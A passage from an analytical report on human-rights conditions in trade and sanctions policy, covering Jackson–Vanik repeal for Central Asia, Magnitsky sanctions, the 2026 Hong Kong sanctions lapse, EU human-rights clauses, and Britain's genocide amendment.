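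Hardly anyone in Washington publicly defends this arrangement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called the law, in some cases, "an absurd relic of the past" (Haidar 2026, *Jackson-Vanik Repeal Gains Momentum as U.S. Courts Central Asia*). In September 2026, Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, called it a "Cold War relic" (Kemelova 2026, *US Lawmaker Urges End to Cold War-Era Trade Restrictions on Kazakhstan*). He and Carol Miller, a West Virginia Republican, had introduced a repeal bill the previous autumn, alongside an identical one in the Senate (The Astana Times 2025, *US Congress Moves to Repeal Jackson-Vanik, Expand Trade with Central Asia*).

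The condition survives partly because it has little economic effect. Tariffs are already at the ordinary rate, so few companies will spend heavily on lobbying for repeal, and the Congressional Research Service expects repeal to have limited short-term effect on trade. There was also not much trade to affect. In 2022 the United States imported $2.7 billion of goods from Kazakhstan, $59 million from Uzbekistan and $1 million from Tajikistan.

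Repeal, however, takes an act of Congress, and floor time is scarce. Members have introduced bills for Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan in successive Congresses since 2001, and by the end of 2023 no committee had sent one to the floor. Jeff Ehrlich, head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Kazakhstan, says in Fakti.bg's *The US cannot lift trade restrictions with Kazakhstan imposed during the USSR* that almost nobody supports the law now but that there is "no critical mass in Congress to repeal it".

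Congress lifted the Jackson–Vanik conditions for Vietnam and Russia when they joined the World Trade Organization, because American exporters stood to lose if it did not. (It paired the change for Russia, in 2012, with the Magnitsky sanctions on Russian officials.) The same concern has not led Congress to lift them for Tajikistan, a member since 2013, or Kazakhstan, a member since 2015, whose markets are much smaller.

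An old condition can also gain new uses. Daniel Runde of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, complained in Asia-Plus' *Central Asian nations seek termination the application of the Jackson Vanik amendment* (2024) that Jackson–Vanik had become a "broad-spectrum human rights lever" against a few former Soviet republics. Some rights advocates want to keep it for that reason. According to the Congressional Research Service, two American non-governmental organisations urged the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2020 to respond to worsening repression in Tajikistan, partly by pressing the State Department to stop certifying the country.

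Tajikistan's record since then supports their concern. Human Rights Watch's *Tajikistan* (2026), a news release about a United Nations review of the country, reports that the authorities closed more than 500 non-governmental organisations in 2022, and that police reportedly killed up to 40 people in the Gorno-Badakhshan region that May. The case for keeping the law is that Congress can grant permanent status only once, so it should get something in return.

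Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, argued the opposite in 2023, writing that the three countries still had work to do on human rights but that permanent status would give the United States "greater leverage to push on these issues", according to Kun.uz (2023). Neither side has much evidence. Presidents kept certifying Tajikistan while its government dismantled civil society, so the threat has not restrained it. China's record since 2002 does not suggest that permanent status adds leverage either. The advocates also face a legal difficulty, because the certification concerns emigration, and a government can repress its opponents while letting people leave.

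Interest in uranium and other minerals improved the chances of repeal in 2026. In July Senator Steve Daines of Montana, who leads the effort in the Senate, said he hoped Congress would act by the end of the year, according to UZA (2026), Uzbekistan's state news agency. At a 2 September hearing of the House committee responsible for trade, three of the five witnesses supported repeal and a fourth encouraged Congress to consider it, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Takes Center Stage in U.S. House Critical Minerals Hearing* (2026).

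No vote on repeal seems to have followed. CBS News' *House passes Russia sanctions bill, overcoming opposition from Democratic leaders* reports that the House then left Washington until after the November election. In October Azattyq Asia was still asking, in *Почему отмену поправки Джексона — Вэника для Центральной Азии обсуждают много лет*, why Congress had discussed repeal for so many years without passing it. Any bill Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

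Azerbaijan was released from another old condition much faster. A 1992 law barred direct American military aid until Azerbaijan stopped blockading and attacking Armenia, though presidents of both parties had usually waived it each year. The President could end this restriction himself by determining that Azerbaijan had complied, but he could not release the country from Jackson–Vanik in the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump moves to end decades-old restrictions on Azerbaijan over its long conflict* (2026), Donald Trump signed the determination on 1 December 2026, during a visit by Azerbaijan's president, although the peace treaty with Armenia was still unsigned.

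## Magnitsky-style sanctions on named officials

By 2012 Congress had a commercial reason to release Russia from Jackson–Vanik. Russia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 22 August, but the United States could not claim everything Russia had promised the other members as long as it put a condition on ordinary tariffs for Russian goods. Russia already charged its ordinary tariffs on American goods under a 1992 agreement. However, American companies could not rely on Russia's new commitments on services, and their government could not take Russia to WTO dispute panels. European and Asian competitors had both advantages.

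Russia already met the emigration condition when Congress lifted it. US Congress' *Russia and Moldova Jackson-Vanik Repeal and Sergei Magnitsky Rule of Law Accountability* (2012) begins with a finding that Russians could emigrate freely and dates Russia's full compliance to 1994. Many members still did not want to give Russia permanent normal trade status without responding to the death of Sergei Magnitsky.

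Magnitsky was a tax adviser in Moscow to Hermitage Capital, an investment fund. He accused police officers of stealing three of the fund's companies and using them to obtain a fraudulent tax refund of $230 million. The officers he accused then investigated him. He spent almost a year in detention without trial and died in a Moscow prison on 16 November 2009, aged 37. In 2011 President Medvedev's Human Rights Council concluded that his arrest was illegal, that eight guards had beaten him with rubber batons on his last day, and that an ambulance crew had to wait outside his cell for more than an hour while he was dying. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights disagreed that the arrest was illegal, but held Russia responsible for failing to protect his life and for his ill-treatment.

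William Browder, who ran the fund, lobbied in Washington for visa bans and asset freezes on the officials involved. A House bill on the subject, introduced in April 2012, had 80 co-sponsors, 41 Democrats and 39 Republicans, according to ProPublica's *H.R.4405*. The Obama administration wanted to lift Jackson–Vanik without attaching sanctions. It had already barred some of the officials from the United States without publishing their names, and it feared that a public list would damage relations with Moscow.

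In July 2012 the Senate Finance Committee, which is responsible for trade, combined the two proposals in the *Russia and Moldova Jackson-Vanik Repeal and Magnitsky Rule of Law Accountability Act* (2012). The committee's sanctions would have applied worldwide, but the House limited them to Russia. The House passed the combined bill by 365 to 43 on the third anniversary of Magnitsky's death (The Moscow Times, 2012). The Senate then passed it by 92 to 4, and Obama signed it on 14 December.

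This was an odd form of linkage, because Congress asked nothing of Russia. Russia would get permanent normal trade relations whatever it did about Magnitsky's case, and the bill gave it no way to shorten the sanctions list by making concessions. The condition applied to Obama, who could get the trade bill only if he accepted the sanctions. In the earlier worked example, a deal that is too politically damaging at home for the democracy's government fails unless the autocracy concedes something. Here the American government could satisfy its critics by itself, so the deal did not need a Russian concession.

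### The adoption ban

Russia retaliated within two weeks. On 28 December President Putin signed a law that barred Americans from adopting Russian children. It also created a blacklist of Americans accused of violating the rights of Russians and let the authorities suspend organisations that took American money and engaged in politics. The lower house had passed it by 420 to 7. Its supporters named it after Dima Yakovlev, a Russian toddler who died in Virginia in 2008 after his adoptive father left him in a hot car.

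Americans had adopted about 60,000 Russian children over the previous two decades. Hundreds of families had applications under way when the ban began on 1 January 2013, and some had already met the child they hoped to adopt. Thousands marched against the ban in Moscow that month. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had unlawfully discriminated against the Americans who challenged the ban in that court.

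The ban also ended an adoption treaty between the two governments. The treaty tightened the checks on American families, partly because of cases like Yakovlev's, and had been in force for less than two months when Putin signed the law. Russia gave notice to terminate it. Meanwhile, Russia kept its new trade status, and both countries continued to carry out New START, their treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

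Sanctions on officials therefore left the larger agreements in place, but Russia retaliated by ending a smaller one, on adoption, that had nothing to do with Magnitsky. A government that retaliates can choose which form of cooperation to end, and Russia's choice hurt American families and Russian orphans without affecting the officials on the list.

In April 2013 the United States published its first list, with 18 names. Representative Jim McGovern of Massachusetts had proposed about 280. The next day Russia published 18 names of its own, including American officials connected with the treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

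### How a name gets onto the list

The 2012 act required the President to list everyone who he determined, based on "credible information", had taken part in Magnitsky's detention, abuse or death, helped conceal responsibility for them, profited from them, or joined in the fraud Magnitsky had uncovered. The list also covers people responsible for killings, torture and other gross violations against those who expose official crimes or defend human rights in Russia.

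Legislators and outsiders can both propose names for sanctions. The President must consider information from the leaders of ten congressional committees, and credible data from other governments and from non-governmental organisations, including Russian ones. If the chair and senior minority member of one of those committees jointly ask about a person, the President must answer within 120 days. The two come from opposing parties, so neither party can start this procedure alone.

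The act requires only credible information, a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and gives the person no hearing before the listing. Once listed, he cannot enter the United States, and the Secretary of State must revoke any visa he holds. The government freezes any property he has in the United States or that an American person or company holds, and Americans may not deal with it. Many foreign banks also avoid listed people because the banks need access to dollars.

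The President can remove someone for any of three reasons:

- credible information shows that the person did not do what he was listed for;
- a court has dealt with him appropriately;
- he has changed his behaviour significantly, paid an appropriate price and credibly promised not to do it again.

The executive can soften these sanctions in several ways. The President can put a name in a secret annex if he considers doing so vital to national security, and he can exempt people in the annex from the asset freeze. The Secretary of State can waive the visa ban, and the Treasury can waive the freeze. In most of these cases, the administration must give Congress fifteen days' notice and a justification. Each year it must also report how many names it has added and, if it added few or none, explain why.

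### The global act and the 2017 order

Congress extended Magnitsky sanctions worldwide in the Global Magnitsky Human Rights Accountability Act of December 2016, and President Trump widened them by executive order a year later. *A Journey of 20* (Moiseienko, Musni and Van Der Merwe, 2023) notes that the act covered only "significant" corruption, while the order covers corruption of any size and reaches the leaders of government bodies that engage in it.

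| | 2012 act | 2016 act | 2017 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the abuse happened | Russia | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Victims covered | Magnitsky, whistleblowers and defenders of rights | Whistleblowers and defenders of rights | Anyone |
| Corruption | Only the fraud Magnitsky uncovered | Significant corruption | Any corruption |
| President's duty | Must submit a list | May impose sanctions | May impose sanctions |
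| National emergency needed | No | No | Yes, renewed every year |

The change from "must" to "may" gave the President discretion. In October 2018, after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul, the leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used the request procedure. The Trump administration sanctioned 17 Saudis but gave the senators no finding on the crown prince. When the deadline passed in February 2019, the administration said the President could decline to act on such a request. Section 502B, the rule on military aid, likewise does not require a President to judge an ally.

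The executive can also ease sanctions on a person without removing them from the list. Dan Gertler, an Israeli businessman sanctioned over mining deals in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, reportedly received a Treasury licence in January 2021 that gave him access to his American assets. The Biden administration reportedly revoked it that March.

Congress originally set the 2016 act to expire after six years. It removed the expiry date in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in the same law that suspended Russia's normal trade relations. Congress had granted those relations in 2012 alongside sanctions that remained in force after the suspension.

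### Versions in other countries

Other democracies soon passed similar laws. Silingardi (2026) compares the American system with four of them in *Unilateral human rights sanctions*. All use asset freezes and travel bans, but they differ in scope.

| | Adopted | Corruption covered | Who decides on names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | October 2017 | Yes | The cabinet |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | Yes, under separate rules of April 2021 | The Foreign Secretary |
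| European Union | December 2020 | No | The member governments, unanimously |
| Australia | December 2021 | Yes | The foreign minister |

Legislators often pushed for these laws. The European version grew out of a Dutch initiative in 2018, when Pieter Omtzigt and other Dutch members of parliament put forward a motion on a Magnitsky act. The EU left Magnitsky's name out of the title so that the law would not seem aimed at one country.

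Many governments reject this approach. Silingardi reports that members of the Group of 77, a bloc that now has 134 mostly developing countries, have long regarded sanctions imposed without UN Security Council approval as a way for powerful states to interfere in other countries' affairs. China and Russia often side with these countries. Poor countries rarely sanction rich ones because their economies are seldom large enough for the sanctions to do much damage.

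### Why legislators turned to individuals

Trade embargoes had lost much of their appeal by the end of the 1990s. The Security Council had imposed sweeping ones on Iraq, the former Yugoslavia and Haiti, and reports for UNICEF and other UN bodies documented the damage to public health. Exceptions for food and other necessities did not prevent enough of this harm, so the Council moved towards freezing the assets of particular people.

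Statistical studies suggested that broad sanctions could also make governments more brutal. Reed Wood's *A Hand upon the Throat of the Nation* (2008) compared countries year by year from 1976 to 2001 and found more state repression in those under sanctions. Wood argued that rulers who feel threatened protect their core supporters and crack down on everyone else. Dursun Peksen's *Better or Worse?* (2009) found that sanctions between 1981 and 2000 were associated with more disappearances, extrajudicial killings, torture and political imprisonment, even when the sanctioning government's stated goal was to improve human rights. Extensive sanctions did more harm than partial ones.

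Cause and effect are hard to separate here because governments often attract sanctions when they are already becoming more repressive. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2020), in *Precision-guided or blunt?*, tried to correct for this with data on American sanctions from 1976 to 2012. They found no harmful effect on basic human rights on average, and some improvement in women's rights. The claim that broad sanctions increase repression is therefore less certain than the older studies suggested. Neither Wood nor Peksen could test Magnitsky-style sanctions, since their data end more than a decade before the first Magnitsky act.

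Legislators also had a political reason to prefer sanctions on individuals. Freezing a prison doctor's bank account costs American exporters nothing, unlike revoking China's trade status, as the US had threatened to do in 1994. In 2012 Congress gave exporters access to the Russian market and human rights advocates a sanctions list, so almost no member had to choose between the two groups.

### What happens to the people listed

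Moiseienko and colleagues studied the first 20 people the United States sanctioned for corruption under its Global Magnitsky program. They counted the three Gupta brothers from South Africa as one case, for a total of 18. In a third of the cases, they found no discernible effect except media attention. In the rest, the most common effect was that someone actually froze the person's assets.

It is also hard to tell how much the sanctions themselves achieved. In half of the 18 cases, authorities in the person's own country had already acted, for example by investigating or convicting him. Yahya Jammeh, the former ruler of the Gambia, had lost an election and gone into exile eleven months before the United States listed him. The United Kingdom was the only other country to follow with its own sanctions, which it did in more than a third of the cases.

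All 20 people were listed for corruption. Such sanctions may well affect human-rights abusers less, because a businessman who moves money through foreign banks has more to lose from an asset freeze than a prison guard with a local salary. The European evidence is consistent with this. In *Effectiveness of the EU global human rights sanctions regime*, a study for the European Parliament's human rights subcommittee, Portela, Tilahun and Peez (2025) counted 116 people and 33 organisations on the EU's list in April 2025. The listings had not frozen significant assets, largely because most targets were low-level officials with no money in the EU.

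The EU mostly lists people who took part in an abuse. It could also list banks and large companies whose owners might have influence with the ruler, but it leaves them out. Portela and colleagues see an advantage in this approach, since a list based on guilt looks more like justice and less like foreign policy. However, it also means the people listed usually cannot change what their government does.

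The choice of countries weakens the claim to impartial justice. Russians make up between 70 and 75 percent of the individuals, depending on which of the study's counts is used. The list includes some Israelis but generally leaves out abuses in other countries that are the EU's security partners. The only removals the study mentions followed the deaths of two listed people, so there is little evidence here that the prospect of removal has changed anyone's behavior.

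Silingardi thinks all five systems meet a need, because human rights law has few means of enforcement, and that they may sometimes add to the pressure on abusers. But he considers them more useful for expressing condemnation than for reliably changing behaviour, especially when the target's state is powerful.

### Recognition and deterrence

Supporters reply that this is the wrong test. A government that officially names a torturer gives his victims some of the recognition their own courts denied them. Moiseienko and colleagues point out that if the aim is condemnation, the sanction succeeds as soon as it is imposed. They also warn that many effects cannot be measured accurately, so researchers who find no effect should not conclude that there was none.

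The boldest claim for these sanctions is that they deter other officials. Nobody can count the abuses that officials decided against for fear of losing a visa, but one Russian case is discouraging. Judge Sergei Podoprigorov was on the first American list for his part in keeping Magnitsky in detention. In 2023 he presided over the court that sentenced Vladimir Kara-Murza, an opposition politician who had campaigned for Magnitsky laws abroad, to 25 years in prison. But Podoprigorov was already on the list and had little more to fear from it, so his case is weaker evidence about officials who still hope to stay off it.

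Both arguments depend on governments being consistent about whom they list. If listing an official recognises his victims, taking him off while he is still doing the same work withdraws that recognition. An official who expects to be taken off the list in the next trade negotiation also has less reason to refrain from abuses.

### Hong Kong sanctions and the trade talks

Targeted governments have treated such sanctions as something to negotiate over. In June 2016 a Russian lawyer, Natalia Veselnitskaya, argued against the Magnitsky Act at a meeting with members of Trump's campaign, where Russia's adoption ban also came up. Sanctions can also disrupt separate agreements. The EU's investment agreement with China stalled because of a dispute that began when the EU sanctioned Xinjiang officials in March 2021.

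The dispute over Hong Kong in 2026 concerned sanctions that the United States imposed after Beijing introduced a national security law there in 2020. They worked like Magnitsky sanctions but were based on laws specific to Hong Kong. *Is the end of US sanctions on some Hong Kong officials* (Lin, 2026) reports that the United States listed 48 officials in six rounds between 2020 and 2025. Some listings depended only on a national emergency that Trump declared in Executive Order 13936. Others were also based on the Hong Kong Autonomy Act of 2020, which requires sanctions on people whom the State Department names in a report to Congress.

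Trump renewed the national emergency over Hong Kong in July 2025, when the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Hong Kong* (2025) still called the situation "an unusual and extraordinary threat". He let it lapse a year later. On 17 July 2026 the Treasury lifted sanctions on nine of the 48 people and moved the other 39 to a less severe sanctions list. The Straits Times' *US lifts some Hong Kong sanctions imposed by Trump, autonomy status unchanged* instead counts 38 of 49 people still under sanctions.

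The three explanations for the change do not agree:

- China's commerce ministry said the United States had made commitments on Hong Kong at trade talks in Madrid in 2025 and was now carrying them out, as reported in Xinhua's *China welcomes U.S. decision not to extend Hong Kong-related national emergency* (2026).
- A Treasury spokesperson told AP that the government was streamlining its sanctions so that they did not duplicate each other.
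- Secretary of State Rubio said that circumstances had changed and denied that there had been any easing, according to Mycroft (2026), in *US sanctions on 39 Hong Kong, mainland officials to remain in place*.

The Treasury's explanation fits the 39 people whom another law already covered, but not the nine for whom the emergency was the only basis. Rubio did not say what had changed, and the State Department's own report on 2025 found that the authorities had "systematically degraded" Hong Kong's autonomy and freedoms.

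China's account fits the dates better. The Madrid talks came after the 2025 renewal, and by July 2026 Trump could keep a promise about Hong Kong by doing nothing. But the ministry also announced that the executive order would end, which the State Department denied, so its account is not reliable in every detail. The ministry also had an interest in presenting the lapse as a concession China had won.

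In August, eight Democratic House members and one Democratic senator objected in a letter to Trump (Office of Rep. McGovern, 2026). They wrote that, if China's account was right, relief for these officials had served as a "bargaining chip in unrelated trade negotiations". They also asked what the United States had promised in Madrid and whether there had been any progress in freeing Jimmy Lai, a publisher imprisoned in Hong Kong. The signatories included McGovern, who had proposed the long list of Russians in 2013.

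The letter also says that most property of the 39 on the lighter list stays frozen, but that they may now import goods and that companies in which they own a majority are no longer blocked automatically. It adds that many banks do not check the lighter list. The letter says that any American assets of the nine must be released, but the law firm Baker McKenzie reports that assets frozen before 14 July stay frozen. The letter also calls Raymond Siu Hong Kong's sitting police commissioner, while The Standard's *US removes nine Hong Kong and mainland officials from sanctions list* describes him as a former commissioner.

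The Trump administration had listed six of the nine officials in March 2025. It could have protected those listings by naming the six in a report under the Autonomy Act, and the signatories asked whether it would now do so for all nine. Sanctions that rest on an emergency lapse unless the president renews the emergency each year. This applies to both the Hong Kong listings and those under the 2017 order, whereas the 2012 and 2016 Magnitsky acts were written to work without an emergency.

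The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Washington Let Hong Kong's Emergency Order Expire* argues that such sanctions were never likely to move Beijing, which treats its control of Hong Kong as beyond negotiation. If that is right, the United States may have gained something in the trade talks by giving up a measure that was achieving little. The South China Morning Post editorial *US sanctions list disrupts relations with China* (2026) welcomed the change and complained that the remaining sanctions still antagonised Beijing. By contrast, Khoo of the campaign group Hong Kong Watch wrote in *The US owes the people of Hong Kong an explanation* that the United States had drawn a line in 2020 and then let it disappear.

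Nothing suggests that Hong Kong's government made any human rights concession in return. On 15 July, the day after the emergency lapsed, its national security police raided two bookshops and arrested five people. AP reported that China had freed the pastor of an underground church earlier that month after Trump raised his case with President Xi, but that appeal was made separately, and no one has shown that it was connected to the sanctions. Rubio said the sanctions on the other 39 would not change in the "near future", but acknowledged that the subject had come up in his meeting with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi.

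## Rights conditions in European and British trade policy

The European Union could act against whole governments over human rights long before it began sanctioning individual officials. Since the 1990s it has included human rights clauses in its agreements that allow it to suspend those agreements later. The European Parliament can also block an agreement by refusing consent before it is concluded.

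### The essential-elements clause

Under the international law of treaties, a state may suspend or end an agreement if the other side seriously breaches a provision essential to its purpose. The purpose of a trade agreement is trade, so torture in the partner country would not normally be grounds for suspending it. The EU avoids this problem by declaring respect for human rights and democratic principles an "essential element" of the agreement. A second provision lets either side take "appropriate measures" if the other violates that element. Bartels (2024), in *The EU's Approach to Social Standards and the TTIP*, cites the 2012 agreement with Peru and Colombia, which allows such measures immediately.

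In 1995 the EU adopted a general policy of including a human rights clause in its agreements. It often puts the clause in a broad political agreement and links the trade agreement to that one. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Types of trade agreements and the human rights clause* (2019) gives the example of South Korea, whose trade agreement forms "an integral part" of relations under the political agreement. A breach of the political agreement can therefore justify suspending the trade agreement.

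The measures must comply with international law, and the EU must prefer those that least disturb the agreement. Bartels calls the second requirement counterintuitive, because the purpose of such a measure is to disturb the agreement. Drafters took this requirement from safeguard clauses, where the measures are defensive.

Suspension is a last resort and requires a unanimous decision by the member governments in the Council, according to a document on the European Ombudsman's website. A single government friendly to the partner could therefore block it. Parliament is only kept informed. The rule seems less strict for trade alone. When the European Commission proposed in September 2025 to suspend Israel's trade preferences over the war in Gaza, it said that a qualified majority of governments would be enough, but the proposal lacked even that much support at the time.

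The EU has used the human rights clause mostly against poor countries that depended on its aid. *The Effectiveness of Human Rights Clauses in EU Trade Agreements* (2022), by Van Elsuwege and De Coninck of Ghent University, counts about 24 cases under the Cotonou Agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific states. The EU typically suspended aid or technical cooperation after a coup or a violent crackdown. The paper found only one case after 2014, the suspension of financial support to Burundi. Zamfir's *Human rights in EU trade agreements* (2019) reported that the EU had never used the clause to suspend trade preferences under a trade agreement.

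The EU's partnership agreement with Russia made respect for human rights an essential element, but the EU did not formally suspend the agreement after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 or the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It used sanctions instead. The Commission sees the human rights clause mainly as a basis for dialogue and an incentive to improve. Campaigners quoted in the Ghent study complain that officials raise the same concerns in these dialogues year after year.

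### Parliament's consent

The EU can withhold a benefit more easily than it can take one away, because the European Parliament needs only a majority of the votes cast to refuse an agreement. Parliament has had a consent power over some agreements since 1987, and the Lisbon Treaty extended it to trade agreements generally in December 2009. There is no agreed count of how often Parliament has used this power on human rights grounds, partly because it can delay an agreement for years without voting it down. In 1992 it refused aid agreements with Morocco and Syria. Later examples are the Uzbek and Turkmen cases below and the 2021 freeze on the investment agreement with China.

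### Uzbek cotton

Uzbekistan's 1999 partnership agreement with the EU did not cover textiles. The two sides signed a protocol in April 2011 to add them. At the time, the Uzbek government was sending schoolchildren, students and public employees to pick cotton each autumn. Cotton was one of the country's main exports.

In December 2011 Parliament postponed its decision on the protocol. According to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, Parliament would consider consent only if Uzbekistan gave access to observers from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. Parliament also required Uzbekistan to show "concrete reforms" with "substantial results" against forced and child labour, as quoted by Eldridge (2016) in *European Parliament agrees Uzbek trade deal*.

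The government stopped the mass use of younger children in the harvest in 2012. As children left the fields, officials made more adults, such as teachers and nurses, take their place. The government let the ILO monitor the harvest from 2013 to 2015. According to a European Parliament summary, the 2015 mission found that child labour had almost disappeared but could not conclude the same about forced labour. Independent monitors reported that officials were still sending students and public employees to the fields in 2016.

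Parliament's trade committee nevertheless recommended consent in November 2016 by 31 votes to 4. Its rapporteur, Maria Arena, said that progress allowed the EU to go ahead but promised to stay "extremely vigilant", according to The Diplomat's *EU Moves Uzbek Textile Deal Forward* (2016). Human rights groups objected that the state was still using forced labour on a massive scale. On the day of the final vote, a member asked for a delay because the ILO would not finish its report on the 2016 harvest until January, according to the European Parliament (2016) record. Parliament still gave its consent, by 564 votes to 100 with 41 abstentions, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU parliament approves textiles trade deal with Uzbekistan ending five year stalemate*.

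In its resolution, summarised in *Extension of the provisions of the EC/Uzbekistan Partnership and Cooperation Agreement*, the European Parliament described its consent as encouragement for further efforts. It also said it might ask for the agreement's suspension if forced labour did not end. But by consenting, Parliament gave up its power to withhold consent, and only the Commission and the Council could act on a request for suspension.

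Members who voted for consent could later point to a good outcome. Islam Karimov, who had ruled since before independence, had died in September 2016, and his successor, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, gradually dismantled the system of forced picking. The ILO found no systematic forced or child labour in the 2021 harvest. The larger gain therefore came after Parliament had given up the condition, which weakens the case for crediting the condition, and the change of president explains the gain at least as well.

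The condition probably deserves more credit for the ILO's access and the end of child labour, because Parliament had asked for both and Uzbekistan delivered both while it waited. But Uzbekistan was also under pressure from others. Clothing companies were boycotting its cotton, the United States had put it in the lowest category of its human-trafficking report in 2013, and the World Bank wanted monitoring in the areas where it funded projects.

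In May 2026 the European Parliament approved a broader agreement with Uzbekistan by 493 votes to 104, with 45 abstentions, according to its *EU–Uzbekistan Enhanced Partnership and Cooperation Agreement* (2026). This time it asked for an assessment, within three years, of whether the core elements of the agreement, including human rights, were being carried out.

### Turkmenistan's long wait

The EU and Turkmenistan signed a partnership agreement on 25 May 1998, and Turkmenistan ratified it in 2004, but it has still not taken full effect. The European Parliament's foreign affairs committee suspended work on it in May 2016 because of what the European Parliamentary Research Service (2016) called "severe human rights concerns".

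In March 2019 the European Parliament voted by 589 to 54, with 23 abstentions, for a list of benchmarks that it wanted the EU to set before Parliament approved the partnership agreement with Turkmenistan. The list, in *Partnership and Cooperation Agreement with Turkmenistan* (European Parliament, 2019), ranged from the separation of powers to an end to arbitrary travel bans. Two human rights groups reviewed many of the same subjects in *EU-Turkmenistan Dialogue* (International Partnership for Human Rights, 2026).

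| What Parliament asked for in 2019 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Freedom for non-governmental organisations to operate | No room for independent groups or public criticism of the government |
| An end to torture and enforced disappearances, and news of the missing | No information given to a UN committee about documented disappearances; no torture case yet examined under the relevant criminal law |
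| Visits by UN and other human rights monitors | UN monitors still refused entry |
| Free access to information | Wide internet censorship; reported raids to seize satellite equipment |
| An end to the persecution of journalists and activists | Murat Dushemov, an activist due for release in June 2025, sentenced to eight more years |
| An end to arbitrary travel bans | Journalists Nurgeldy Khalykov and Soltan Achilova still barred from going abroad |

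There has been some movement on forced labour, also on Parliament's list. In May 2026, the EU and the ILO started a project to prevent forced and child labour, mainly in the cotton harvest. At their yearly human rights dialogue in June, the EU praised Turkmenistan's cooperation but also raised reports of torture and asked for dates for the overdue UN visits, according to *EU-Turkmenistan* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Ismailov (2026) notes in *EU-Turkmenistan Human Rights Dialogue Presses Ashgabat on Rights* that Turkmenistan let a Reuters team travel unescorted this year, though he thinks it unclear whether this means a real opening.

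The benchmarks have had little effect, partly because Turkmenistan loses little by ignoring them. An interim trade agreement has been in force since 2010, and trade with the EU has reached €1.4 billion, according to Trend's *Our trade turnover with Turkmenistan reaches €1.4B* (2026). The two sides also cooperate on transport, energy and education. The European Parliament is withholding the political status of a full partnership, but the Turkmen government already has much of the practical benefit.

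The benchmarks were also much harder to accept than the Uzbek condition. Uzbekistan could let the ILO in and take children out of the fields without giving up political control, but independent courts, free media and free association would threaten the Turkmen government itself. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the benefit was small and c, what the autocracy loses by making the concession, was large.

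But consent would not necessarily have worked better. In proposed amendments to the 2019 resolution, collected by Parltrack, members observed that the interim trade agreement had brought no substantial improvement in Turkmenistan, and that similar agreements had not led to meaningful reform in Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. If Parliament wants to avoid rewarding Turkmenistan's government, refusing consent at least does that.

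Turkmenistan has the world's fourth-largest gas reserves, and the EU has grown more interested in the region. In February 2026, Parliament was discussing ratification of the agreement with Turkmenistan as the Turkmen president prepared to visit Brussels for energy talks (Arab News, *Turkmenistan’s president to visit EU for talks on energy, EU ambassador says*, 2026). The agreement was still unratified in October. In November, Turkmenistan asked for a stronger legal framework, and EU officials noted the request and again raised the country's human rights obligations (The Brussels Times, *EU urges Turkmenistan to act on human rights and climate commitments*).

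### Australia refuses the clause

The EU's human rights clause has also stopped an agreement with a democracy. In 1996 and early 1997 the EU and Australia were negotiating a framework agreement on trade and other cooperation, and the EU insisted on including its standard clause. John Howard's government refused to sign a treaty that made trade conditional on human rights, though it was willing to affirm its support for them in a political statement.

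The disagreement was mostly about principle. Australia already had elections, independent courts and a free press, so the clause did not require it to release anyone or repeal any laws. But it would have given a foreign body legal grounds to suspend the agreement over Australia's domestic policies, and critics suspected that the government was worried about scrutiny of its treatment of Aboriginal people. The EU had a reason not to exempt Australia, because poorer countries could then have said that the clause was only for them.

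The EU and Australia failed to agree on a treaty, and in June 1997 they issued a non-binding joint declaration instead. This did little practical damage, because they could still reach deals on particular subjects, such as a 1998 agreement to accept each other's product testing. The EU's demand for an essential-elements clause brought no human rights gain either. Australia signed a framework agreement containing such a clause in 2017, twenty years after the declaration.

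This case shows that a country with a good record can refuse a condition because it resents having someone else judge it, so c does not measure how badly a government behaves. The Soviet government, whose record was far worse, gave a similar reason in 1975.

### The British genocide amendment

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom needed its own trade legislation. David Alton, an independent member of the House of Lords, wanted to use the Trade Bill to give judges a role in deciding whether Britain should trade on special terms with a government accused of genocide. He and his supporters were mainly concerned about China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

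British governments had long said that only a competent court could decide whether genocide had taken place. Alton replied that no international court could hear the case. China does not accept the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention. It has not joined the International Criminal Court and can veto any UN Security Council referral to that court. His amendment therefore relied on the High Court of England and Wales. If the High Court made a preliminary finding that a trading partner had committed genocide, Britain's bilateral trade agreement with that country would end.

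The Lords passed the amendment in December 2020. The Commons rejected it on 19 January 2021 by 319 votes to 308, with 33 Conservatives voting against the government. On the same day, the US Secretary of State declared that China was committing genocide in Xinjiang.

Ministers argued that elected politicians, not judges, should decide on trade agreements. They also pointed out that Britain was not negotiating one with China, so the amendment would not have changed any existing trade. China would also almost certainly have stayed away from the hearing, so the court would have had evidence from only one side. Supporters thought that a finding by independent judges would be harder to dismiss than a vote by politicians.

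The Lords tried again with weaker versions. In one, a court finding would have led to a debate in Parliament instead of ending the agreement automatically. In another, a parliamentary committee of former senior judges would have examined the evidence. The Commons rejected both and adopted a compromise from Bob Neill, the Conservative chairman of its justice committee, and this became section 3 of the Trade Act 2021.

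Under section 3, a parliamentary committee can publish a finding that there are credible reports of genocide in a country with which Britain plans a trade agreement. The government must respond. If the committee is not satisfied, it can ask for a debate and vote on a motion, and ministers must make time for them. The vote does not stop the negotiations, and the procedure covers only prospective agreements.

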